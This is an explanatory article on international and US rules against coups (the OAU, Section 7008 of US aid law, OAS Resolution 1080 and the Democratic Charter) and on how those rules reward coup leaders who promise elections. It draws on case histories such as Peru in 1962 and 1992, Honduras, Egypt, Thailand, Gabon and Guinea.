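# International rules against coups, and how they reward promises of elections

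## Coups, promised elections and the treatment of coup governments before 1991

Anti-coup rules are provisions of national law or treaties that penalise taking power by coup. The United States has had one, a ban on aid, since the mid-1980s. The Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body of the Americas, adopted one in 1991, and the African Union and ECOWAS, the bloc of West African states, later did the same. Under these rules, a coup government may lose foreign aid, its seat in a regional organisation or its access to trade and finance. It can usually get these back by holding an election. Coup leaders therefore have a reason to promise a vote whether or not they intend to hold one, which makes it hard to judge whether the rules prevent coups or mainly encourage such promises.

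### Terms

A coup is an illegal and overt seizure of executive power by soldiers or other insiders of the state. This definition follows *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011), a dataset that Powell still updates. The dataset counts an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. By that standard, the Greek colonels' coup of 1967 succeeded, and the August 1991 coup against Mikhail Gorbachev failed because it lasted only three days. Because the plotters must come from inside the state, Tanzania's removal of Idi Amin from Uganda in 1979 was an invasion, not a coup. The 1953 overthrow in Iran counts as a coup because Iranians carried it out, though they would probably not have done so without the CIA.

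In a self-coup, an elected leader illegally seizes powers that belong to the legislature or the courts, as President Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups between 1950 and 2022, using a slightly wider definition that includes any sitting national leader. Powell and Thyne exclude self-coups from their data because nobody removes the chief executive, and a rule that applies only to the overthrow of a government does not cover them for the same reason.

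A promissory coup is one whose leaders publicly promise to hold elections and restore democracy as soon as they can. The term comes from *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo 2016), which uses it for coups against elected governments. One of the paper's cases is Haiti in 1991, where the general in charge called his coup "a correction of the democratic process" but never held the promised elections.

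Recognition is other states' decision to treat the new rulers as the country's government. Withholding it can hurt a small state badly. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) mentions the case of General Manuel Orellana, who had just seized power in Guatemala when the United States withheld recognition, and who resigned around the turn of 1931 as a result. Suspension is a milder step, in which an organisation excludes a government from its meetings and decisions while the state remains a member. Under Article 30 of the African Union's founding treaty, which Odinkalu (2025) discusses in *A ruler's shield?*, governments that come to power "through unconstitutional means" are barred from the Union's activities.

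### What a rule might achieve

An anti-coup rule could have any of four effects. It could deter plotters, because they expect a penalty. It could reverse a coup by restoring the ousted government, although the best-known restorations, in Haiti in 1994 and Sierra Leone in 1998, took foreign troops as well as disapproval. In Sierra Leone, a Nigerian-led West African force removed the junta and reinstated President Tejan Kabbah (Omorogbe, *A club of incumbents?*). The rule could also bring about an election, which gives voters a say in who governs next but may do nothing for the ousted leader. Or it could change only what the new rulers say, so that they announce an election date, collect the aid and stay in power. Each effect needs to be assessed separately, because success at one is poor evidence of success at another. A rule that reliably produces elections might even weaken deterrence, if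 plotters learn that holding a vote will free them from the penalty.

Goemans and Marinov use a small model to show how deterrence and elections are connected. A plotter compares a coup with the status quo, which is worth *s* to him. The coup succeeds with probability α, and failure is worth nothing. If it succeeds, he can try to keep power or call an election. Trying to keep power works with probability β and is then worth 1. An election is worth *m*, the value to him of the median voter's preferred policy. He tries to keep power if β is at least *m*, and calls an election otherwise. Success is therefore worth V, the larger of β and *m*, and he attempts the coup only if αV is at least *s*.

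Foreign donors can seldom act fast enough to change α, since most coups are over in hours, but they have months or years to lower β by withholding money from a ruler who will not hold a vote. In an invented example, α is 0.6, β is 0.8 and *m* is 0.5. Because β is higher than *m*, the plotter would stay in power if he won, and the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 to him. If the threat to cut aid lowers β to 0.4, he would call an election after winning, and the attempt is worth only 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The threat then deters a plotter whose status quo is worth 0.40, while one whose status quo is worth 0.20 still goes ahead and calls an election if he wins. The same penalty therefore deters some coups and turns others into elections, and the coups that still happen are by people with a lot to gain from changing the government even if they cannot keep power. Goemans and Marinov call one version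 of this the "guardian coup", in which the army throws out an unpopular government and offers a fresh vote.

The model's weakness is that it treats calling an election as letting the voters decide. It doesn't include the option of announcing an election and then postponing it, or of running in it and winning. If donors pay when the election is announced, β may hardly fall, and neither the deterrence nor the election follows.

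### The Organisation of African Unity

For most of the Cold War there was no standing international rule against coups. The charter of the Organisation of African Unity (OAU), which African states founded in 1963 and later replaced with the African Union, prohibited interference in the internal affairs of states. According to Odinkalu, the prevailing view was that how a government had come to power was its own country's business.

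The OAU condemned violent coups and the assassination of leaders in principle. In practice, Omorogbe finds, it usually accepted whichever government had effective control of the territory and let that government take the country's seat. Some members tried to deny recognition to the governments that coups had installed in Ghana in 1966, Uganda in 1971, Liberia in 1980 and Chad in 1982, and they failed each time. The OAU did reject white minority rule in Rhodesia and apartheid in South Africa, but coups were too common among its own members for it to treat coup governments the same way. Omorogbe counts 61 successful coups in Africa from the OAU's founding to the end of 1989, by which time more than half of the continent's states had at some point had a military government that displaced a civilian one. Excluding all such governments might have left the OAU with few states to represent, and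 it would have required the votes of leaders who had themselves come to power in coups. When 15 states founded ECOWAS in 1975, seven had military rulers, by Odinkalu's count.

### Argentina and Peru in 1962

Donors outside Africa did sometimes punish coups. Goemans and Marinov argue that the United States and the former colonial powers judged coups by the Cold War allegiance of the people involved, so they helped some plotters, thwarted others and often did nothing. They cite an account of a 1962 conversation in which President John F. Kennedy and his ambassador to Brazil agreed to support military intervention as long as it was against the left. Kennedy responded in opposite ways to coups in Argentina and Peru that year, and Cold War alignment explains only part of the difference.

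The Argentine military removed President Arturo Frondizi in March, after followers of the former president Juan Perón won elections in several provinces. According to *Estados Unidos y el golpe contra Frondizi*, officers had been pressing him harder since he refused to support Cuba's exclusion from the OAS and refused to ban Peronism. Hershberg (2024), in *John F. Kennedy, Arturo Frondizi, and a "Hopping Mad" US Ambassador*, cites Frondizi's own papers as evidence that he suspected people at the American embassy of conspiring with hardline officers, though this is not evidence that they did.

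The president of the Senate, José María Guido, took over as next in line under the constitution. About two weeks later Edwin Martin, the State Department official responsible for Latin America, advised Secretary of State Dean Rusk to continue relations. His *Memorandum From the Assistant Secretary of State for Inter-American Affairs* argues that Guido controlled the country, that the succession was constitutional in form, that most parties went along with it, and that further delay would raise the risk of an outright military dictatorship. Martin thought a presidential election unlikely before 1963 and did not expect the new Congress to meet soon. Rusk agreed on 14 April. US aid from a $150 million package would depend on railway reform, financial stabilisation, development planning and more attention to social justice, but not on an election.

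Peru's armed forces seized power on 18 July, after a month in which they had alleged fraud in the presidential election, according to Realtime1960s' *Coup d'état in Peru*. The State Department suspended nearly all aid the next day, Realtime1960s' *President Kennedy Welcomes Ecuador's President to Washington* reports. This time there was no constitutional successor to point to. Kennedy found the contrast awkward. In *Meeting on Peruvian Recognition*, the Miller Center's tape of a White House meeting on 30 July, he recalled his brother Edward asking why he supported one coup and not the other, and joked that he could tell the difference only after thinking about it for a while.

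Venezuela wanted broader action. Its president, Rómulo Betancourt, refused to recognise any government that had come from the military overthrow of an elected one, and his foreign minister, Marcos Falcón Briceño, asked Kennedy to back a meeting of OAS foreign ministers. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* shows that Falcón Briceño wanted an instrument providing for measures against any future military coup in the Americas. This was the outline of an anti-coup rule, almost thirty years before the OAS adopted one. Kennedy was wary of a meeting and preferred to deal with Peru directly, because the Peruvian public had hardly reacted to the takeover, Argentina and Chile were about to recognise the junta, and a failed meeting would strengthen it. Falcón Briceño also told him that the Peruvian officers had gone ahead with the coup despite knowing they would lose American cooperation.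 He had reason to say this because he was arguing for stronger measures, but if he was right, the prospect of a penalty did not deter them.

The penalty led the junta to promise free elections for the following June and to say that foreigners could observe them. About a month after the coup, TIME reported in *Peru Giving In*, the United States resumed relations and $83 million of economic aid for the year, but withheld about $22 million in arms aid to make the junta keep its promise. In March 1963 the junta removed its own leader, General Ricardo Pérez Godoy, accusing him of wanting to become dictator, but his successor kept the election date of 9 June, as Realtime1960s notes in *Peru Shakes Up Military Junta*. Peruvians voted that day and elected Fernando Belaúnde. So in 1962, without any standing rule, a donor was already cutting aid and restoring it in return for a promised election, and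 most of the economic aid came back some ten months before the vote.

### Promises without rules

Many other coup leaders made such promises before the rules existed. When the Free Officers overthrew Egypt's monarchy in 1952, their formal leader, General Muhammad Naguib, said that the first measure would be to recall the previous parliament and ensure that the proceedings were constitutional. He lost the struggle within the movement to Gamal Abdel Nasser, who stayed in power. In Turkey in 1960, General Cemal Gürsel wanted a quick return to civilian government, and his side prevailed over younger officers who wanted to keep power and reform the country first. Goemans and Marinov use both cases to show that successful plotters often disagree about what to do with power. A promise of elections may express the sincere wish of one faction, or it may be meant to calm the public while the factions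 struggle for control. Powell and Thyne do not code coup leaders' motives because, they observe, these leaders almost always talk about democracy and freedom.

Bermeo's *Supplemental Material* (2016) gives a rough count of how common such promises were, based on the formal takeover statements of coups against democracies from 1958 to 2014. About a third of those before 1989 promised a return to democracy, including Burma and Pakistan in 1958, South Korea in 1961, and Turkey in 1971 and 1980. After 1989, 11 out of 13 did. The list is short and leaves out coups against kings and dictators, so Naguib is not on it, but the rise is still large enough to need explaining. The rules cannot explain every promise made since, because about one coup leader in three was already making them. A promise also did not determine what happened later. Burma was a democracy again by 1962, but the army took power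 a second time that year and promised nothing.

### What changed around 1991

During the Cold War, a coup government that lost Western aid could turn to Moscow, so Western governments were wary of pressing a friendly junta too hard on elections. The Soviet collapse removed that risk, and Western donors began to attach political conditions to their aid. The European Community committed itself in 1991 to defending democracy in this way, and Goemans and Marinov list European suspensions of aid after coups in Haiti in 1991, Burundi in 1993 and Niger in 1996, among others. When Major Daouda Malam Wanké, the head of Niger's presidential guard, took power in 1999, he quickly assured the European Union that elections would follow and asked for aid. According to Goemans and Marinov, aid paid for some 80% of the state's operating budget.

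African governments were shifting too, but more slowly. In July 1990 the OAU's heads of state committed themselves to popular participation in government and to consolidating democratic institutions. Ten more successful coups took place between January 1990 and May 1997 before the organisation began refusing to recognise the people who carried them out.

Goemans and Marinov tested the effect of the Soviet Union's fall using data on more than 200 coups. Their proxy for outside pressure was a country's dependence on Western aid. Between 1960 and 1990, this dependence had no relationship with how soon elections followed a coup. Afterwards, countries that depended more on Western aid tended to hold competitive elections sooner. *Coups and Democracy*, the published version of their study, reports that most successful coups before 1991 installed durable rulers, while most of those since have led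 to competitive elections. Goemans and Marinov reason that coup leaders' plans did not cause the Soviet Union's fall, so it works as a kind of natural experiment. That seems fair for Western pressure in general, but it does much less to isolate the effect of the written rules, because the conditions on aid, the loss of Soviet patronage and most of the rules arrived within about a decade of one another. The American ban on aid is the useful exception, since Congress enacted it while the Soviet Union could still offer an alternative.

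## The United States ban on aid after coups, from 1984

The first version of the ban applied only to El Salvador, where members of Congress feared a coup in 1984. The foreign aid act for fiscal year 1985 required cutting off the country's funds if the military deposed its elected president. A year later Congress extended the clause to any "country whose duly elected Head of Government is deposed by military coup or ...". The Congressional Research Service's *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2020) found some version of the clause in every foreign aid appropriation since then. It lists two purposes for the ban, discouraging military takeovers and expressing American disapproval of them.

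The clause is now Section 7008 of the yearly act that funds the State Department and foreign aid, so it lasts only as long as Congress keeps repeating it. The fiscal 2026 wording comes from *H.R. 7006* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which the House passed on 14 January 2026. *FINAL*, a summary by the Foundation for Middle East Peace, describes that bill as in effect the version that the House and Senate had negotiated. The bill's Section 7008 is identical to the fiscal 2024 text. Congress then made the State Department bill Division F of a larger package, the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2026* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which became Public Law 119-75 on 3 February. For that division, Congress adopted the explanatory statement written for H.R. 7006, which is a good sign that the text carried over unchanged. A later House bill, *H.R. 8595* (U.S. Congress), repeats the prohibition.

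### The legal test

Section 7008 applies when a "duly elected head of government" loses office to a military coup or decree, or to a coup or decree "in which the military plays a decisive role". No statute defines "duly elected", but the phrase excludes coups against kings, juntas and other unelected rulers. The section also excludes self-coups.

Congress added the "decisive role" wording later, and it covers only coups that happen after the act's enactment. Congress passes a new act almost every year, so, read literally, this year's ban would not cover a "decisive role" coup from last year unless it also counted as a military coup. This makes no difference when soldiers take power openly, but it could matter when they act through a parliament or a court.

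The section sets no deadline or form for deciding whether a coup has taken place, so the executive branch, which makes the decision, can leave the question open indefinitely. Other bans in the same act give officials less room. Section 7007 names Cuba, North Korea and Iran, so it requires no finding about events. Section 7012 applies to any government more than a year behind on its debts to the United States, which anyone can check against the accounts. Ghana, which has an elected government, was under that ban in August 2025, according to the Millennium Challenge Corporation (2025). This US agency funds large development programmes and reports each year on which poorer countries the law excludes from economic aid. H.R. 7006 does require the Secretary of State to wait at least seven days after consulting the appropriations committees before telling a government, or the public, that the United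 States is suspending its aid.

Once officials make the finding, they must stop direct assistance to the government under the four parts of the act that cover bilateral economic aid, security assistance, multilateral assistance, and export and investment assistance. The Congressional Research Service's updated briefing, *Coup-Related Restrictions in U.S. Foreign Aid Appropriations* (2025), explains that Congress has authorised many kinds of aid "notwithstanding" such restrictions, including humanitarian and some health funds, counternarcotics support, education, debt restructuring and antiterrorism assistance for internal security forces. Aid to promote democracy is exempt too. Programmes run by non-governmental organisations can often continue because the money does not go to the government, and officials can redesign others to comply. H.R. 7006 also protects the work of the Peace Corps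 and two small development foundations.

The Congressional Research Service finds that, in practice, the ban mostly stops military aid administered by the State Department. It usually also stops the Pentagon's main programme for training and equipping foreign forces. Section 7008 doesn't mention Pentagon money, but the law authorising that programme forbids assistance that any other law prohibits.

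A coup government can still lose a lot of aid. In December 2022 the Millennium Challenge Corporation signed a pair of agreements with Benin and Niger to repair the road corridor between the port of Cotonou and Niamey, Niger's capital. It terminated Niger's agreement after the 2023 coup there, according to its *Programmatic Updates*. The agreement with Benin is worth $406 million, about half of which is a local contribution.

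Since fiscal 2023 the Secretary of State has been able to waive the ban for individual programmes by certifying to the appropriations committees that the waiver is in the national security interest. Congress said it wanted to "improve consistency and transparency". Officials would have less reason to avoid finding that a coup had taken place if they could keep an important programme running afterwards. The record since then is too short to show whether this worked. The United States applied the ban to Niger and Gabon after their coups in 2023, but it had also applied it to Mali, Burma, Guinea and Burkina Faso between 2020 and 2022, before the waiver existed or within months of its adoption.

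The ban ends when the Secretary certifies that "a democratically elected government has taken office". The act sets no deadline for this either, and certification allows aid to resume but does not require it.

### How officials avoided the finding

The Congressional Research Service briefing describes seven cases in which officials declined to invoke the ban after soldiers removed a leader or helped to push him out. The explanations differ from case to case.

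Soldiers arrested the president of Honduras in 2009 and forced him into exile. The OAS suspended Honduras, and the State Department accepted that a "coup d'état" had occurred, but it denied that it was a "military coup", because the legislature and the courts had endorsed what the soldiers did. Congress later changed the section's title from "military coups" to "coups d'état". In 2010, the military in Niger ousted a president who had extended his own rule beyond its legal limits, and the State Department suggested that he was therefore no longer "duly elected".

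During mass protests in 2013, Egypt's military deposed an elected president, suspended the constitution and installed an interim president. The African Union suspended Egypt, but the US State Department never issued a determination on whether this was a coup, and officials offered no legal argument for not doing so. From fiscal 2014 onwards, Congress made money available for Egypt, with conditions, regardless of other provisions of law, which helped to protect the Egyptian programme from Congress's own ban.

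Three more presidents resigned under pressure. In Burkina Faso in 2014, military commanders pressed the president to step down during protests, and American officials called the events a "popular uprising". In Zimbabwe in 2017, the army seized key facilities and pushed President Robert Mugabe to resign, which he did after the ruling party had removed him as its leader. The State Department did not call it a coup. It could also have argued that Mugabe was not duly elected, since it had previously stated that his re-election in 2013 "did not represent the will of the Zimbabwean people". Calling it a coup would have changed little, because other laws already prohibited the aid. In Algeria in 2019, the army chief called on parliament to impeach the president, who resigned instead, and American officials did not comment publicly on whether it was a coup.

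In 2021 Chad's president died of battlefield wounds and a military council took over, bypassing the head of the National Assembly, who was next in line under the constitution. American officials did not call this a coup. A possible reason is that the section covers the deposing of an elected head of government, and the council had not deposed one.

### What plotters can learn from the cases

Under these decisions, a plotter gains some advantage from a president's signed resignation, a vote by parliament or a court ruling in his favour. It also helps him if there are crowds in the street or if the leader he removes has outstayed his term. None of this changes who holds power afterwards. There is no direct evidence that any plotter chose his method with Section 7008 in mind, and a resignation or a court ruling may also help him at home by persuading other officers and civil servants to go along.

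Appearances explain only part of the pattern. Egypt's military openly removed an elected president and still escaped the ban, probably because Egypt is important to the United States. But importance has not always been enough. The ban applied for years to Thailand, an American treaty ally. Officials have also been inconsistent about what counts as an election. When soldiers in Gabon overthrew President Ali Bongo in 2023, his family had ruled for more than half a century and his opponents were calling his latest re-election fraudulent. The United States still applied the ban, which requires that the overthrown leader was duly elected, even though Mugabe's disputed re-election had been grounds for doubting that he met this requirement.

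According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes*, once the new rulers are firmly in control, policymakers must choose between punishing them to force a transition and keeping relations good enough to preserve American access and influence. A formal finding of a coup makes it harder to keep up those relations.

Doubt about whether Washington will make a finding weakens the ban, as the first section's invented example shows. After a successful coup, the plotter had a 0.8 chance of keeping power without an aid cut and a 0.4 chance with one, and calling an election was worth 0.5 to him. Suppose the chance of a finding is even, and he must decide whether to call an election before he knows the outcome. His chance of keeping power then averages 0.6, which is better than the 0.5 he gets from an election, so he tries to stay. Since the coup itself succeeds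 with probability 0.6, the attempt is worth 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, compared with 0.30 if the aid cut were certain. A plotter whose status quo is worth 0.35 would therefore attempt a coup that a certain aid cut would have deterred, and he wouldn't plan to call an election. With these numbers, he prefers an election only if the chance of a finding is above 75%.

A deadline for deciding whether a coup has taken place would reduce the doubt. The Congressional Research Service lists this among Congress's options, along with giving Congress or independent third parties a role in the decision. If there had been a deadline in 2013, the State Department would at least have had to argue that the events in Egypt were not a coup. It might well have done so, as it did for Honduras. With a deadline, officials could no longer avoid giving an answer, but they would still interpret words such as "duly elected".

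### Thailand, Gabon and Guinea

By 2020 the United States had lifted at least seven of these bans after elections. The shortest waits between coup and election were about a year, in Mauritania (2008 to 2009) and Mali (2012 to 2013). The longest was in Côte d'Ivoire, where the coup was in 1999 and the ban ended after elections in 2011. The Congressional Research Service briefing that gives these dates doesn't list the winners, and under Section 7008 who wins need not affect whether a ban is lifted.

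Thailand's army took power in May 2014 under its commander, General Prayut Chan-o-cha. The junta promised an election and postponed it repeatedly before holding one under its own rules in March 2019. Prayut remained prime minister, chosen in a joint vote of the elected lower house and a 250-member Senate that the junta had selected. The ban worked as written in that it stayed in place through five years of promises, but the United States lifted it after an election that left the coup leader in office.

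The process was faster in Gabon. General Brice Oligui Nguema overthrew Bongo in August 2023, and the United States applied the ban. The State Department first used the new waiver in 2024, to give Gabon maritime security assistance. The waiver was based on American national security, so the junta could get the aid without holding an election or making progress towards one. Oligui Nguema won the presidential election of April 2025 with more than 90% of the official vote, and the United States then lifted the ban.

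Guinea appears to have followed the same route. The Millennium Challenge Corporation's 2025 list, which describes the law as of 6 August that year, places Guinea under the coup ban. The next list, correct as of 12 August 2026, includes Guinea as a candidate for aid (Millennium Challenge Corporation, 2026). The coup leader, Mamady Doumbouya, had won a presidential election on 28 December 2025 with 86.72% of the vote and taken office on 17 January, according to APAnews' *Ecowas lifts sanctions on Guinea*. His government had banned demonstrations, and Africanews' *Guinea African Union lifts sanctions* (2026) reports that political rivals faced arrest, trial or exile. Once Section 7008 has been invoked, officials can lift it only by certifying that a democratically elected government has taken office, so the Secretary of State presumably certified Doumbouya's.

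In all three countries, the man who led the coup was running the government when the ban ended. Unlike the African Union's charter, Section 7008 does not bar coup leaders from the elections that can end the ban. It also does not require the return of the ousted leader or define "democratically elected" or "duly elected".

An election does not end the ban automatically, however, because the Secretary can refuse to call the result democratic. General Omar al-Bashir, who led Sudan's coup in 1989, went on to win several presidential elections, and the ban stayed in place throughout. Côte d'Ivoire held a presidential election in 2000, the year after its coup, and the ban lasted another decade. American relations with the winner probably affect the Secretary's decision. The United States had other serious disputes with Bashir, including over terrorism, and little wish to help him. Plotters on good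 terms with the United States can reasonably expect the Secretary to judge their election more generously.

### Elections in the statute, promises in diplomacy

Under the statute, full aid can resume after a coup only once a newly elected government has taken office. Announcing an election date does not meet this condition. On paper, this is stricter than Kennedy's treatment of Peru in 1962, when a promise of elections was enough to restore most economic aid.

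Diplomats can resume aid earlier if they avoid invoking Section 7008. In Honduras in 2009 and Niger in 2010, officials suspended aid as a matter of policy, as though the section applied, but without invoking it. The Congressional Research Service notes that this left them free to restart some aid before democratic elections. A junta can then bargain by offering a transition timetable, because diplomats are able to reward it. Once officials have invoked the section, they have much less to offer, since even a junta that seems sincere must wait for the vote. The flexibility is useful when a sincere faction needs help against officers who want to stay in power, but insincere factions can also exploit it.

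Congress has since added narrower exemptions to the law itself. In fiscal 2020 the section exempted aid for democratic elections and for public participation in democratic processes. By fiscal 2024 it also exempted aid "to support a democratic transition", and H.R. 7006 keeps those words. This aid requires a transition to support, so a coup government that announces one may qualify for money that a government with no plans for elections cannot get. Officials must first consult and notify the appropriations committees. The exemption covers only assistance for the transition, whereas aid can resume in full after an election.

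### The countries under the ban in 2026

The coup ban applied to Burkina Faso, Burma, Mali, Niger and Sudan as of 12 August 2026, according to the Millennium Challenge Corporation. Its list covers only countries with an annual income per head of $8,105 or less, so it would omit any richer country under the ban. The table combines this list with the Congressional Research Service's account of earlier decisions.

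| Country | Coup | US decision under Section 7008 | Position on 12 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | 1989, again in 2021 | Applied since the 1989 coup | Under the ban |
| Thailand | 2014 | Applied, lifted after the 2019 election | Eligible |
| Mali | 2020 | Applied | Under the ban |
| Burma | 2021 | Applied | Under the ban |
| Guinea | 2021 | Applied, no longer in force | Eligible |
| Chad | 2021 | Never applied | Ineligible over human trafficking |
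| Burkina Faso | 2022 | Applied | Under the ban |
| Niger | 2023 | Applied | Under the ban |
| Gabon | 2023 | Applied, lifted after the 2025 election | Eligible |
| Madagascar | 2025 | Open | Eligible if "consistent with law" |
| Guinea-Bissau | 2025 | Open | Eligible if "consistent with law" |

Soldiers took power in Madagascar in October 2025 and in Guinea-Bissau that November. Both countries are on the 2026 list of candidates, each with a footnote that makes its place depend on what the law allows. The list from August 2025, before the coups, has no such footnotes. The footnotes do not mention Section 7008, but the coups are the obvious explanation for them. The footnotes suggest that nine or ten months after the coups, officials had not settled whether the ban applied. In the meantime, neither government is formally classed as a coup government under American law.

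The ban has not brought elections in Mali, Burkina Faso or Niger. The Council on Foreign Relations' *A Dubious Turn in the Sahel* finds that the Biden administration largely enforced it there, so a lack of enforcement does not explain this well. Some people now want the United States to work with these governments anyway. In Semafor's *Debatable*, a contributor who claims to have been the first official of any government to condemn Mali's 2020 coup argues that the region's people have largely rallied behind the new regimes, and wants Washington to offer them a better alternative to Russia and China. An administration that took this advice could use the law's existing exemptions and waiver, and the juntas would not need to promise a vote in return.

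### The effect of the aid cuts

In 2025 the Trump administration cut foreign aid heavily and dismantled the US Agency for International Development (USAID), which had run much of the country's civilian aid. This left Section 7008 legally intact, but the threat to withhold aid is weaker when a government expects to receive less of it.

Ending USAID programmes probably weakened the ban less than it weakened American bargaining power in general. The ban mainly stops military assistance, which the State Department and the Pentagon run. Much of USAID's work went through non-governmental organisations that could often carry on after a coup, so ending it removed a good deal of money that Section 7008 would not have stopped. Diplomats now have less to bargain with when they hold back new projects while a junta delays an election, or offer help with reconstruction and public services once it has held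 one.

The cuts also left less aid for a coup to end. Elected governments lost American aid in 2025 without having had a coup, so officers could no longer assume that avoiding one would keep their country's aid safe. The ban can still do real damage where the United States is training the army or, as in Niger, has committed money to a large project.

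## The Organization of American States and its Democratic Charter, from 1991

In June 1991 the OAS adopted the kind of standing rule that Venezuela had wanted in 1962. Unlike the American aid ban, the rule leaves the decision to a meeting of governments. The OAS has little money of its own to withhold, so its main penalty is to take away a government's seat. Member states and international lenders decide whether to impose more expensive penalties, such as an aid cut or an embargo.

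### Resolution 1080

The OAS's rule against coups began as a duty to meet. *AG/RES. 1080 (XXI-O/91)* (1991), usually called Resolution 1080, requires the Secretary General to call a meeting of the Permanent Council, the members' ambassadors in Washington, after any "sudden or irregular interruption of the democratic political institutional process" or of an elected government's legitimate exercise of power. The Council can then convene the foreign ministers or the General Assembly, in which every member has a vote. All of this must happen within ten days.

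The ministers or the Assembly may adopt "any decisions deemed appropriate", but the resolution names no penalty. An ousted president could therefore count on a prompt discussion of his case, though he had no guarantee that the organization would act.

The wording covers more than Section 7008 does. It refers to institutions as well as elected governments, so it applies to a president who shuts down his own legislature. The preamble leaves recognition policy to each member, so any of them could keep dealing with the new rulers.

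### Peru in 1992

Fujimori shut down Congress on 5 April 1992. According to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights' *The Situation Since April 5, 1992*, his government also closed the main courthouse and put the heads of both chambers of Congress under house arrest. By 23 April it had dismissed 13 Supreme Court justices, the eight members of the constitutional tribunal and another 130 people from the courts and prosecutors' offices.

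The foreign ministers met in Washington on 13 April. Excerpts in *Documents on Democracy* (1993) show that they appealed for "the immediate reestablishment of democratic institutional order" and asked states to reassess their relations with Peru and aid to it, taking into account the pace of the return to democracy. Fujimori therefore had a reason to offer a timetable. The Los Angeles Times (1992) reported that the ministers also kept their meeting formally open while a delegation went to Lima, and could consider sanctions if Fujimori refused to give way.

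On 21 April, while the delegation was in Lima, Fujimori announced a twelve-month plan. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Peru Given 12-Month Plan for Democracy*, he would hold a referendum on his emergency measures on 5 July, open a "national dialogue" about the constitution in August and put the results to the voters on 8 November. The OAS objected to the July referendum because it would let him rule as a dictator in the meantime and delay the return to democracy.

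By then the United States had suspended $167 million in aid. On 16 May an OAS committee in Lima threatened further sanctions, including a cut-off of World Bank loans. Two days later Fujimori flew to the ministers' next meeting, in Nassau. The Los Angeles Times' *OAS Reserved as Fujimori Vows Reforms* (1992) reports that he spent most of a forty-minute speech defending what he had done, and that a delegate from Grenada remarked during it that "this man hates democracy". But Fujimori dropped the referendum and agreed to hold elections within "no more than five months" for a constituent assembly, which he had flatly refused until that day.

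The ministers took note of his commitment the same day. They urged a return to representative democracy at the earliest opportunity, "thereby facilitating complete restoration of international aid and assistance". They did not make the aid conditional on reopening the old Congress.

The election took place on 22 November, about a month later than Fujimori had promised. The government asked the OAS for observers, but Peru's main parties opposed the request because there was no national consensus on the vote. The government also postponed the municipal elections from November to late January. The Commission records that the new body was to amend the constitution and to legislate until 28 July 1995, when the constitutional term ended. Fujimori's supporters won a majority. The constitution the body wrote in 1993 allowed a president to run for immediate re-election, and Fujimori won again in 1995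 and governed until 2000.

The threat of sanctions evidently had some effect, since Fujimori agreed in Nassau to what he had refused in Lima, and he did hold the vote. But the election put little of his power at risk. The presidency wasn't on the ballot, so he stayed in office throughout. He had already purged the courts, and the vote replaced a hostile legislature with a friendly one. The ILD's *Picking up after Fujimori's 1992 coup* concludes that Peru "sidestepped economic sanctions and international ostracism", and adds that the new congress never passed the measures needed to carry out the promised reforms. The ILD, a Peruvian institute, contributed proposals to those reforms and so has a stake in the story.

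### Haiti in 1991 and Guatemala in 1993

In Haiti and Guatemala the lawful authorities did return, though it is hard to give Resolution 1080 much of the credit.

The OAS reacted immediately to the coup against Haiti's president, Jean-Bertrand Aristide. The Permanent Council called a meeting of foreign ministers on 30 September 1991, as soon as the army had overthrown him, and on 2 October the ministers declared their support for his government, according to the resolution that the OAS's Secretary General sent to the United Nations (Baena Soares (1991), in *Appui au gouvernement démocratique d'Haïti*). A trade embargo followed. The officers stayed in power for three years, and in 1993 they signed an agreement to let Aristide return and then broke it. He came back in October 1994, after American troops had landed with the authority of the UN Security Council. Until then, diplomacy had achieved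 little beyond preserving his claim to the presidency.

Guatemala's president, Jorge Serrano, copied Fujimori in May 1993. He dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court and suspended parts of the constitution. Within about a week he had lost power, and the legislature soon chose the human rights ombudsman, Ramiro de León Carpio, to replace him. The OAS sent a mission, as it had in Peru, and business leaders worried about losing access to the American market. The main difference from Peru was that Guatemala's Constitutional Court kept sitting and ruled against Serrano, and the army eventually sided with the court, whereas in Lima the army had occupied the courthouse. Outside pressure probably helped in Guatemala because officials who could use it against Serrano were still in office.

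### Suspension and the Democratic Charter

On 14 December 1992, three weeks after Peru's vote, the OAS added a penalty to its founding treaty through the *Protocol of Washington*. Two thirds of the members can suspend a state "whose democratically constituted government has been overthrown by force", provided that diplomacy has failed. The same majority can lift the suspension, and the Protocol does not require an election or set any other condition for doing so. The clause also does not fit what had just happened in Peru, where the democratically constituted government itself used force.

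Mexico refused to sign the *Protocol of Amendments to the Charter of the Organization of American States* (1992). It objected that outsiders cannot impose democracy and that isolating a state does nothing to strengthen democracy. The OAS prints this objection with the Protocol's list of ratifications. The Protocol came into force in September 1997, but only among the states that had ratified it. Haiti signed but is not listed among them.

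The General Assembly adopted the Inter-American Democratic Charter in Lima on 11 September 2001. The Charter was meant to deal with presidents like Fujimori as well as with military coups. The political scientist Thomas Legler (in *Por qué el escudo para la democracia en las Américas*) writes that its first Peruvian backers wanted to spare other countries what Peru had gone through under Fujimori. The Charter is a resolution, not a treaty, so much of its effect depends on how members choose to interpret it.

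The Democratic Charter starts with help for governments that want it. Under Article 17, a government that thinks its democratic process is at risk can ask for assistance. Under Article 18, the Secretary General or the Permanent Council can propose a visit, but only with that government's prior consent. The Council then assesses the situation and may decide on steps to preserve democracy. *A Quick Look At The Inter-American Democratic Charter Of The OAS* (Rudy, 2005) notes that the General Assembly invoked Article 18 for Nicaragua at its June 2005 meeting in Florida, but did nothing when Bolivia's president resigned during the meeting.

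Article 19 names two situations that, while they last, are "an insurmountable obstacle" to a government's participation in the OAS. The Charter defines neither, but the first, an "unconstitutional interruption of the democratic order", describes an ordinary coup. The second, an "unconstitutional alteration of the constitutional regime that seriously impairs the democratic order", could describe a self-coup or the work of a president who dismantles the courts over several years.

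If there is an alteration, Article 20 lets any member state or the Secretary General call a meeting of the Permanent Council without the consent of the government concerned. The Council can try mediation. If that fails, or if the matter is urgent, it must call a special session of the General Assembly. Legislators and judges whom a president has removed cannot call a meeting themselves and would have to persuade a foreign government or the Secretary General to do so.

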